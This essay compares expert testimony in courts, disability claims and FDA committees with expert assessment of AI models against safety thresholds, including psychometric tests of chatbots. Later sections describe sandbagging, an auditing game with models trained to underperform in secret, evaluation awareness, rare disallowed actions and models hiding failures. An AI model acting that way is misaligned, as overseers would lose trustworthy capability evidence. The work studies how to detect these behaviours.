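The relationship factor would have counted against some recent reports. NPR found that SecureBio got four business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra instead of the agreed five, after narrowing the scope of its work. Under the evaluators' standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

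Consistency between experts is the factor most likely to mislead. Reassuring opinions may agree only because they all rely on the developer's logs, and the first team to find a dangerous ability will usually contradict everyone who looked before. If five teams report that a model can't break out of a browser and a sixth shows it doing so, the sixth team is right, provided others can repeat the attack. A committee should rely on consistency mainly for opinions that nobody can check directly, such as whether a model could replace a scarce weapons specialist.

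### An expert who withholds her data

Supportability is hard to judge when the expert won't show her evidence. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a vocational expert relied on private job surveys. The claimant's lawyer suggested that she black out her clients' names, but the judge said he wouldn't require it.

The Supreme Court was reviewing whether "substantial evidence" supported the ruling, meaning more than a trace and enough for a reasonable mind to accept the conclusion. Justice Kagan, for the majority, reasoned that an expert with strong credentials, a good record and convincing answers might be believable without the data. If the expert had no good reason to withhold the data, her refusal could greatly weaken her testimony, or even suggest that she had invented her figures. Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, thought that numbers nobody could check weren't enough to deny a man his benefits.

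*Biestek* sets a minimum standard that a ruling must meet to survive review in court. It doesn't show that relying on such an expert is wise. The first decision-maker to see the case must answer a harder question, whether the claim is more likely than not to be true, and can usually get more evidence by asking for it.

METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration is a similar case, except that Anthropic, the company being judged, had insisted on removing the evidence. A regulator who wanted to rely on METR's estimate should first ask to see the full version in confidence. If Anthropic refused without a good reason, the regulator could fairly assume that the removed evidence was unlikely to help the company.

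### An opinion that nobody challenges

Peter Griffiths fell seriously ill on a package holiday in Turkey in 2014 and sued the tour operator, TUI. The microbiologist Hugh Pennington wrote a short report concluding that the hotel's food or drink had probably caused the illness. TUI called no expert of its own and chose not to cross-examine him. After the evidence had closed, it told the judge that the report had gaps in its reasoning. The judge agreed and dismissed the claim.

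The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that result in *TUI v Griffiths* (2023). In an English civil trial, a party that wants the court to reject a witness's evidence on an important point must normally put its criticisms to the witness. This is fair to the witness, whose reputation may suffer, and lets the court hear his answer. Pennington's report was thin, but he might have been able to fill the gaps if questioned. A court can still reject an opinion without this challenge if it contains an obvious mistake, rests on facts the evidence contradicts, or offers no reasoning.

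AI developers would do well to tell testers why they doubt an alarming report before dismissing it. For example, if a committee thinks the testers gave the model unrealistic tools, it should raise this with them first, because they may have rerun the attack without those tools.

Accepting a reassuring report because nobody has challenged it would be dangerous. A court can let a party decide whether to challenge an expert, because that party bears the loss if it stays silent. But nobody represents the public when a developer's committee considers a report that its model is below a threshold, so even a weak report may go unchallenged. The committee has to challenge the report itself or appoint someone to argue that the model has crossed the threshold.

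### What judges do when examiners split

Hawaii offers unusually good evidence of how decision-makers use experts who disagree. Its law required three clinicians to examine each felony defendant whose mental state was in question and to report separately. The psychologists Gowensmith, Murrie and Boccaccini compared the reports with each other and with the judges' decisions.

*Field Reliability of Competence to Stand Trial Opinions* (2012) examined how often experts agreed on whether defendants could understand their trial and help with their defence. All the examiners agreed in 71% of first evaluations, and in 61% of later ones, after doctors had tried to restore the defendant's competence. *How Reliable Are Forensic Evaluations of Legal Sanity?* (2013) found less agreement about defendants' sanity at the time of the crime. The examiners were unanimous in only 55% of 165 cases, compared with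 the 25% expected from three people tossing coins.

Judges followed the majority of examiners in 91% of the sanity cases. When they disagreed with the majority, they usually found the defendant sane. When they disagreed in the competence cases, they more often found the defendant incompetent. They may have been leaning towards the mistake they thought less harmful, though the researchers didn't ask them for their reasons. A wrong finding of insanity may excuse someone who should have gone to prison. A court that wrongly finds a defendant incompetent can still try him later, but it can't easily undo an unfair trial.

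Following the majority is quick, and it is a sensible default if a judge can't tell which expert is better, but it discards information about how divided the experts were. In *Field Reliability Influences Field Validity* (2017), Gowensmith and colleagues studied people whom Hawaii's courts had found not guilty by reason of insanity and later released from hospital. About a third of the patients whose examiners had all supported release were back in hospital within three years, compared with about seven in ten of those whose examiners had split.

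The numbers were small, and experts may split simply because a patient is difficult to assess. A decision-maker can therefore treat a split as a possible sign of a difficult case. A committee should worry more about a two-to-one opinion that a model is below a threshold than about a unanimous one, even if it would count both as majorities for release.

### How often the FDA overrules its committees

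The US Food and Drug Administration asks committees of outside specialists to vote on many difficult drug decisions, but it doesn't have to follow their votes. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the agency departed from its committees' recommendations 22% of the time between 2008 and 2015. In about three-quarters of those cases, the agency was more cautious than the committee.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) covered 2010 to 2021 and found fewer departures, 12%, with a different pattern:

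| Committee's vote on a new drug | What the agency did |
|---|---|
| In favour | Approved it 97% of the time |
| Against | Declined to approve it 67% of the time |

The agency almost always followed positive votes but overruled a third of negative ones. The two studies' results probably differ partly because a company can return with better data after a rejection, so a study that follows drugs for longer will count more eventual approvals. An approval two years after a negative vote may reflect new data rather than disagreement with the vote.

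The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went against its expert advisory committee when it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. In November 2020, ten of the committee's 11 members voted that the main trial didn't provide primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved it in June 2021, and three members resigned. The agency's reason was that the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and that this was reasonably likely to help them. But the committee hadn't voted on that question. Similarly, a developer could ask experts whether its model has reached a threshold for dangerous capabilities and, when they say yes, release it on the ground that the safeguards are good enough. That might be a sound decision, but the experts' votes wouldn't be evidence for it.

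The FDA can overrule outside experts with some credibility because it employs its own scientists and doesn't sell the drug. An AI developer has less credibility when it overrules them because, although it also employs scientists, it sells the model being judged.

### Who rules on AI models, and what binds them

OpenAI leaves the decision to its chief executive, subject to its board. Anthropic has given the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its policy. Expert opinions are evidence for these officers but don't bind them.

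AI companies' own safety frameworks constrain them only loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most of the frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and it wasn't clear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores reflect what companies had promised by late 2025, not what they did, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but a promise to "consider" something is hard to violate, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

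Illinois has gone further with Senate Bill 315, which provides for annual audits. An annual audit can reveal that a company broke its rules months earlier, but it is less useful for stopping a particular release, since a developer that releases a model every two months will release about six between audits.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act, its scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But an alert doesn't oblige the Commission to use any of these powers.

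The White House Accord of September 2026 has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump called it morally binding. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. According to *US AI accord* (Kumari), the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, so two companies could satisfy it with very different audits.

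The Accord now has dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. If a committee ignores its auditor, the Accord gives no official the power to overrule it.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would give an assessor's finding some legal effect. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), each very large developer would have to retain a licensed verification organisation. If the organisation determined that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order restricting the model, but would bear the burden of justifying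 the order, which a court could review.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) reverses the burden of proof in drug law, where the company must show that its product is safe and effective. There is a case for this, since an emergency order can shut down a business overnight, but it means that thin evidence favours keeping the model on the market. The bill also leaves it unclear how sure the assessor must be. Its definition of an imminent catastrophic risk, "a present or impending catastrophic risk", clarifies only the timing.

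In *Check Before Launch* (2026), Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way writes that the bill has a larger gap, because it never requires anyone to rule on whether a model should be blocked before public release. He wants either a government agency or the verification organisations to be required to make that decision before each release. This would place the burden of proof on the developer, who could not release a model without a favourable ruling.

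The FRONTIER Act may change a good deal before a vote. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House sent it to committee the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, its lead Republican sponsor, was hoping for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Instead, Trahan, the lead Democrat, published an outline of a new version on 19 November. The new version would let stronger state laws stand, whereas the original would have blocked many of them (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes. The bill lapses when this Congress ends in January, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers.

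### Whether decision-makers should have to give reasons

Disability officials must explain why they find a doctor unpersuasive. No comparable duty applies to an AI company's officers who reject an assessor's warning.

European courts have gone furthest in requiring such explanations. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), Pfizer challenged an EU ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic fed to farm animals to speed up their growth. The EU's scientific committee had seen no immediate danger to public health. The court upheld the ban because the institutions could act as a precaution while the science was uncertain. But it held that an institution that disregards such an opinion must explain why, with reasoning at least as scientific as the opinion's. The Commission might face a similar duty if it publicly rejected its AI panel's advice. It is less clear that anyone could force it to explain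 why it took no action on an alert.

The most practical argument for giving reasons is that officials who try to write them down may discover they have none. Reasons also help outsiders tell a considered decision from a favour. In June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, after another company reported a way round the model's safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions, but Sexton complains that it didn't explain why or say what had made the model safe. Customers had no way of knowing whether access was restored because engineers had fixed the problem or because of lobbying.

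Critics of such a duty can point out that the disability agency's files are so large that it considers it "not administratively feasible" to explain every factor for every opinion, and it limits the duty mainly to supportability and consistency. A duty can also produce boilerplate. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement, and officers who must explain their decisions may do the same. An honest explanation might also reveal how to get past a safeguard.

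If officers have to explain their decision only when they reject the expert's judgement, agreeing with her is easier than disagreeing. This helps when she has raised an alarm, because ignoring it takes more work. But if she has reported that the model is safe, an officer with doubts could accept her view to avoid writing a difficult memo.

The duty to explain should depend on what the decision-maker does, not on whether they agree with the expert. Anyone who releases a model or relaxes its safeguards would explain why, whatever the experts concluded. The explanation could be two pages long. In it, the committee would give the cut-off and the starting estimate it wrote down in advance, answer the most worrying point in each expert's report, and state what it assumed about the chance that the tests missed something. Sensitive details could go in an annex for the regulator and the assessors,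 who could then state publicly whether the published version was a fair summary.

Someone who imposes emergency restrictions should be able to act first and explain within a couple of weeks. The developer needs the explanation to know what it must fix before the restrictions can end.

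## Where comparisons between models and patients fail

Many of the procedures described so far come from the assessment of patients and claimants. Some guard against experts' mistakes, and these also work for AI models, because someone testing a model can misread a vague question just as a psychiatrist can. Others depend on facts about people, such as how someone with a brain injury usually scores on a memory test. Those facts may be false or meaningless when applied to a model.

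### One patient, many versions of a model

A doctor who examines the warehouse worker on Monday can assume that the same woman will go to work on Tuesday, because there is only one of her and her back usually changes slowly. A developer saves many versions of a model, called snapshots, during training and may run thousands of copies of the one it releases. The copies can have different tools and system prompts (standing instructions that users don't normally see).

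Most results in Anthropic's April 2026 system card, or detailed report, on Claude Mythos Preview come from the final snapshot with safeguards on. Some of the tests for dangerous capabilities used a version without safeguards, and an outside psychiatrist assessed an early snapshot. In its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic applied some results from Mythos 5 to Fable 5. It also reported that it had largely dealt with some behavioural problems by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site. People who use the model through another company's product may not get that fix, so an expert who tested only claude.ai could wrongly conclude that the problems were gone everywhere.

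A chatbot's score also depends on its settings. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, gave chatbots the GAD-7, a questionnaire that scores anxiety from 0 to 21. When they asked one question at a time, ChatGPT scored 12 in extended thinking mode, 7 in standard mode and 0 in instant mode. A later study, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), collects answers from both chat products and the direct connections that software developers use, so the two can be compared.

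An expert has to state which version of the model she examined and how it was set up. For example, she might say that she tested the 3 March snapshot with its refusals switched off, at the highest reasoning setting, with a web browser and a command line. She should also say which changes would make her opinion out of date. Giving the model new tools could overturn a finding that it can't break into a network, though not a finding that it can.

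### No comparable population

An IQ of 70 means someone scored two standard deviations below the average for people of a similar age. Without that comparison group, the raw score would mean very little. Interpreting a GAD-7 score also depends on other people's results. A score of 10 or more counts as at least moderate anxiety because clinicians who interview people with scores that high often find an anxiety disorder.

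Nobody can check a model's score against a separate diagnosis, because no such diagnosis exists. Khadangi and colleagues use the human ranges only to describe where the models' answers fall, and they say the ranges don't establish a diagnosis.

Earlier models can serve as a comparison group, but not a very good one. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about how models behave and identified five traits from 25 models' answers. One trait looked quite different without OpenAI's four models. Results from a group this small depend heavily on which models are in it, and the models that most need judging are likely to be more capable than any in the group.

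The lack of norms matters less for capability thresholds, because most of them are absolute. An expert can see that a model broke out of a browser without knowing how an average model performs. But if a threshold uses a word like "significantly", which implies a comparison, the expert should say what she compared the model with, such as novices using a search engine or the developer's previous model. She should also give the raw result, so that others can choose a different comparison.

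### Low scores and who benefits from them

A claimant and a developer may both benefit from a low score. The agency that would pay the claimant has a financial reason to question her score, but the developer running the tests has a reason not to investigate closely when its model underperforms.

Neuropsychologists use performance validity tests to check whether an examinee is trying. In a typical test, she looks at 50 pictures, then sees each one again beside a new picture and has to say which of the two she has seen before. The task is easier than it looks, and most people with real brain injuries do well on it, so a poor score suggests that she wasn't trying. Someone who guessed every time would get 18 or fewer right only about 3% of the time. A score far below 18 suggests that she knew the answers and avoided them.

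*American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* (Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues, 2021) supports assessing the validity of each test result in all clinical and forensic examinees, not only those the examiner already suspects.

Neuropsychologists commonly set the cut-off for these checks so that no more than about one in ten honest patients fails, which can mean missing about half of those who underperform. At those rates, an examiner who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a patient is underperforming should lower that estimate only to about 6% after a pass and raise it to about 36% after a fail.

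Tests for whether a patient is faking an impairment depend on knowing what a patient with a real impairment can still do. Such a test is hard to build for a model because models have uneven abilities. If a model fails an easy question, the assessor can't assume that it wasn't trying.

### What researchers know about sandbagging

*Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because nobody may know what the model can do. The study therefore gives a model data-analysis tasks with and without a notice that they belong to a dangerous-capability test. A lower score with the notice would show that the model tends to underperform in such tests, but not that it had done so in a real one.

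In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how hard it is to catch models that deliberately underperform. One team hid two such models among five, and a second team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify them without being allowed to train the models. The second team classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. It then had another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, and classified two of the five correctly.

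Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average. But the first team had set out to fool the second, so a model that started sandbagging by accident might be easier to catch. Without reliable error rates, an assessor of AI models can't do the calculation a neuropsychologist can do after a pass or a fail.

Evaluation awareness makes low scores even harder to interpret. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures whether models can tell records of tests from those of ordinary use. It also lists earlier evidence from released models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which said unprompted in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Such awareness was one reason METR doubted Anthropic's alignment tests of Opus 4.6.

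Patients nearly always know that a doctor is examining them. Disability officials allow for this by using evidence from outside the examination, such as a former supervisor's account or video recorded by an insurer. The closest equivalent for a model is the record of what it did in ordinary use, which an assessor can see only if the developer shares it.

If a claimant's test results are invalid, the agency can disregard them, and she may lose for lack of evidence. Disregarding a model's suspicious low score would help the developer, unless the developer has the burden of proof. The expert should report such a score as inconclusive, and the developer should have to obtain a valid one before it can treat the model as below the threshold.

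### What an assessor can do that a doctor can't

An assessor can restart a model from the same snapshot as often as she likes. Khadangi and colleagues ran 525 sessions and varied one thing at a time, such as the therapist's manner or whether the model could see the earlier conversation. A doctor can't repeat an interview this way because the patient would remember the previous ones.

The assessor can also alter the model. In the sandbagging game, training the two underperforming models on one correct answer from the test brought out their full ability. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

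For a capability threshold, the reason for the improvement hardly matters. If one example is enough to bring out a dangerous ability, someone who stole the model could probably do the same, so the committee should use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even if they have not detected any.

This method has limits. It needed a correct answer from the same test, and answers from other tests didn't work, which is a problem for tasks that nobody knows how to do yet. The game also used questions with clear right answers. Finally, underperformance that researchers have planted may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises in ordinary training.

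Looking inside the model is less dependable. The second team used probes, which are simple detectors of patterns in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged deception in one underperforming model, where reading its answers had been much less useful, but they also flagged harmless models. An expert who relies on a probe should report how often it was right about models whose behaviour was already known.

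### Usual functioning, best performance and rare behaviour

American disability rules assess the most a claimant can do in sustained work, through an ordinary working week. A warehouse worker who can lift a heavy box only once, on a good day, isn't fit for her old job. Many AI thresholds instead concern what a model can do at its best, and one success may be enough for an attacker. If a model breaks into a network in 5% of independent attempts, an attacker who can try 100 times has a better than 99% chance of getting in.

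Other safety questions concern things a model does very rarely. If a model misbehaves in none of 10,000 tests, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 3,300, using the usual 95% limit. At that rate, a million conversations would include about 300 incidents. Even that limit assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

A clinical interview is designed to reveal how someone usually functions, and it is a poor way to find the most they can do or the worst they might do. An expert on AI should say whether her opinion concerns a model's typical behaviour or one of these extremes. She should also give the number of attempts behind it, since "we saw no attack" is stronger evidence after 20,000 attempts than after 20.

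### Giving models psychological tests

Some researchers have tried to assess models much as a psychologist would assess a person, often with a Big Five questionnaire, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites earlier work that supports treating such tests of models as valid and reliable, but also three other studies that argue against using them. It also describes evidence that models give more socially desirable answers once they can infer that someone is evaluating them.

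Khadangi and colleagues treated chatbots as therapy clients. The researcher played the therapist, asked about the model's past, relationships and fears, and then gave it clinical questionnaires. The Week's *Can AI feel distress?* (2026) reports that they gave the models breaks of hours or days between sessions. A chatbot can't use a break to think things over as a patient might, because it isn't running between messages.

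ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini described their training as a chaotic childhood and safety testing as betrayal. Claude repeatedly declined the role of client. In the July 2026 version of the study, the anxiety scores depended heavily on how the therapist behaved:

| Therapist's style | Sessions with a moderate or severe GAD-7 score |
|---|---|
| Warm | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy | 96% |
| Neutral | 0% |
| Firm boundaries | 0% |

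Scores also depended on how the questions were presented. ChatGPT's extended thinking mode scored 12 when the questions came one at a time and 0 when they all came at once. ChatGPT and Grok often recognised a complete questionnaire and gave healthier answers. If an expert reported "moderate anxiety", that result would mostly reflect how she had asked the questions.

Some results changed with the therapist's style, but the models returned to the same themes, such as constraint and being replaceable, even when the researchers removed the earlier conversation or replaced the therapy session with a performance review. So there seems to be a stable pattern in what these models write about themselves. Khadangi and colleagues do not claim that it reflects consciousness or suffering.

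### Whether the answers predict behaviour

A questionnaire could still be useful for safety if it predicted what a model does. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), researchers gave 12 open models a Big Five personality questionnaire and another on self-control. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that earlier work of this kind found coherent personality profiles, but that these did not predict the models' choices in behavioural tasks.

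One possible explanation is that human personality traits are the wrong ones to measure. Contreras tested this by writing 300 questions about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times. He also collected 2,500 of their replies to ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of these on the same five traits.

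The questionnaire passed the usual reliability checks, and the models' scores hardly changed from one run to the next. But the average correlation between the models' answers and what people observed was only 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

The result for caution matters most for safety. Human raters judged caution more reliably than any other trait, but their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' own answers. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Only wordiness showed much correlation, at 0.40, and that could have been chance. With 25 models, Contreras can't rule out a moderate relationship for every trait, but he found nothing that would justify accepting a model's account of its own caution.

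### A psychiatrist's assessment of Claude

Anthropic's psychiatrist relied on conversation more than on questionnaires. The psychiatrist spent about 20 hours with the early snapshot of Mythos Preview, in blocks of four to six hours, each a single continuous conversation, and used a psychodynamic approach, looking for unconscious patterns and emotional conflicts behind what someone says.

The psychiatrist found that the model had a "relatively healthy neurotic organization", roughly the profile of someone who functions well but worries too much. The main themes were loneliness, uncertainty about identity and a feeling that it had to earn its worth. The psychiatrist saw no psychosis, severe personality disturbance or antisocial behaviour.

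The psychiatrist also designed a test of 475 short prompts, 400 of them meant to provoke a defensive reply, such as denial or excessive intellectualising. Mythos Preview gave a defensive reply 2% of the time, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4 and 4% for Opus 4.6.

That could be a real improvement in how the models respond to emotional pressure. But another of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the replies. Contreras didn't let any model rate others from the same developer. He also found that on one broad trait, helpful engagement with the user, the models' self-descriptions matched other models' ratings much better than they matched human ratings. If the psychiatrist scored a sample of the replies without knowing which model wrote each one, that would help to show whether Sonnet 4.6 had applied the categories properly.

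Anthropic put the assessment in its chapter on model welfare, as possible evidence about Claude's character and wellbeing. It called the work exploratory and said that the psychodynamic concepts weren't evidence of underlying human-like processes. Its account of the release decision doesn't mention the psychiatrist. Anthropic limited the release to a small number of partners because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. It relied on evidence such as capability tests, uplift trials and expert red teaming to judge the model against its safety thresholds.

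That division was sensible because twenty hours in blocks that long amounts to three to five conversations, which could easily miss rare behaviour. In the same system card, Anthropic reported rare cases of its models taking clearly disallowed actions.

One conclusion does bear on safety. The assessment suggested that Claude was likely to judge its own behaviour and reasoning accurately, even under internal conflict. If that were true, an assessor could put more trust in the model's explanations of what it had done. But an outside research organisation, which interviewed two other snapshots for the same chapter, found that the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which tasks it chose.

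There was also only one psychiatrist, and even trained psychiatrists who watch the same interview often disagree about how well a person can work. A psychotherapist came to a very different view of Claude in *Apparent Introspection in Claude*, concluding that a year of conversations with it showed how easily people project a mind onto fluent language.

### The best case for clinical methods

Defenders of psychological testing can reply that researchers have mostly used the wrong tests. Even in people, Big Five scores rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a particular task, then had them do it. In three tasks, on risk-taking, honesty and giving in to social pressure, the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with their behaviour, which is within the usual range for people.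 Big Five scores predicted almost none of the models' behaviour in the same tasks.

This is good evidence against dismissing everything that models report about themselves. However, the models could see their earlier answers while doing the task, so they may have just acted in line with them. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the models' answers were no longer related to whether they gave in to social pressure, though they were still related to honesty. Separate conversations are the more important test for safety, because someone who asks a model to plan an attack usually won't have given it a questionnaire first.

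The results also varied between models, which would trouble an expert. Within a single conversation, the average correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a fourth task, on implicit bias, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this because people sometimes show the same pattern, but someone who took the stated intention at face value would have wrongly concluded that these models gave less stereotyped answers.

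Another reply is that good clinical tests already account for dishonest answers. *MindShift* (2025) favours the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long clinical questionnaire with scales for spotting unreliable answers. These scales may help show when a model's answers are inconsistent, but their cut-offs are based on people's answers. A model may look evasive on them because its developer trained it to be cautious about describing itself.

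The strongest reply is that a skilled clinician, used to following difficult conversations for hours, may well notice patterns that nobody thought to include in a questionnaire or automated test. Psychiatrists have always worked without being able to see the cause of what they observe. Anthropic tried this approach on the grounds that Claude has many "human-like behavioral and psychological tendencies".

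Researchers could test this claim. Several psychiatrists could each interview the same unnamed models and write down specific predictions, such as which model will admit a mistake without being asked. A separate team would then check these predictions, and those of experienced users with no clinical training, against thousands of the models' replies. If the psychiatrists did clearly better than the users, that would be a good reason to use psychiatrists more widely.

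### What carries over

Most clinical procedure carries over to AI because it guards against the examiner's mistakes. The therapy experiment is another reason to record the assessor's exact wording and to have a second assessor approach the same model in a different style. The rule neuropsychologists apply to every test result would also work well for AI. Each low score in a report would come with a sentence on what the assessor did to bring out the model's best performance, and whether she could tell if the model had fallen short of it.

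Methods for handling error carry over too, but the error figures don't. An IQ test's standard error comes from testing people, so an assessor has to measure the error again for models. Besides repeating the test, she needs to compare the score with what the model does in other settings. Contreras's scores barely changed between runs, so an expert could have put a very narrow range around a score that gave her almost no information about behaviour.

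Diagnoses, norms and trait scores shouldn't count as evidence about whether a model meets a safety threshold, at least until someone shows that they predict the behaviour the threshold covers. A psychiatrist who calls a patient neurotic can draw on long experience of how such patients behave, but no comparable experience exists for models.

A clinician's impression can still suggest what to test. Anthropic's psychiatrist predicted that Claude would tend to suppress distress to perform well. An assessor could turn that into a behavioural test by giving the model tasks it can't finish and checking whether it admits this or covers it up. If it covers up its failures, that finding belongs in the assessor's opinion, whether or not the psychiatrist's diagnosis was right.
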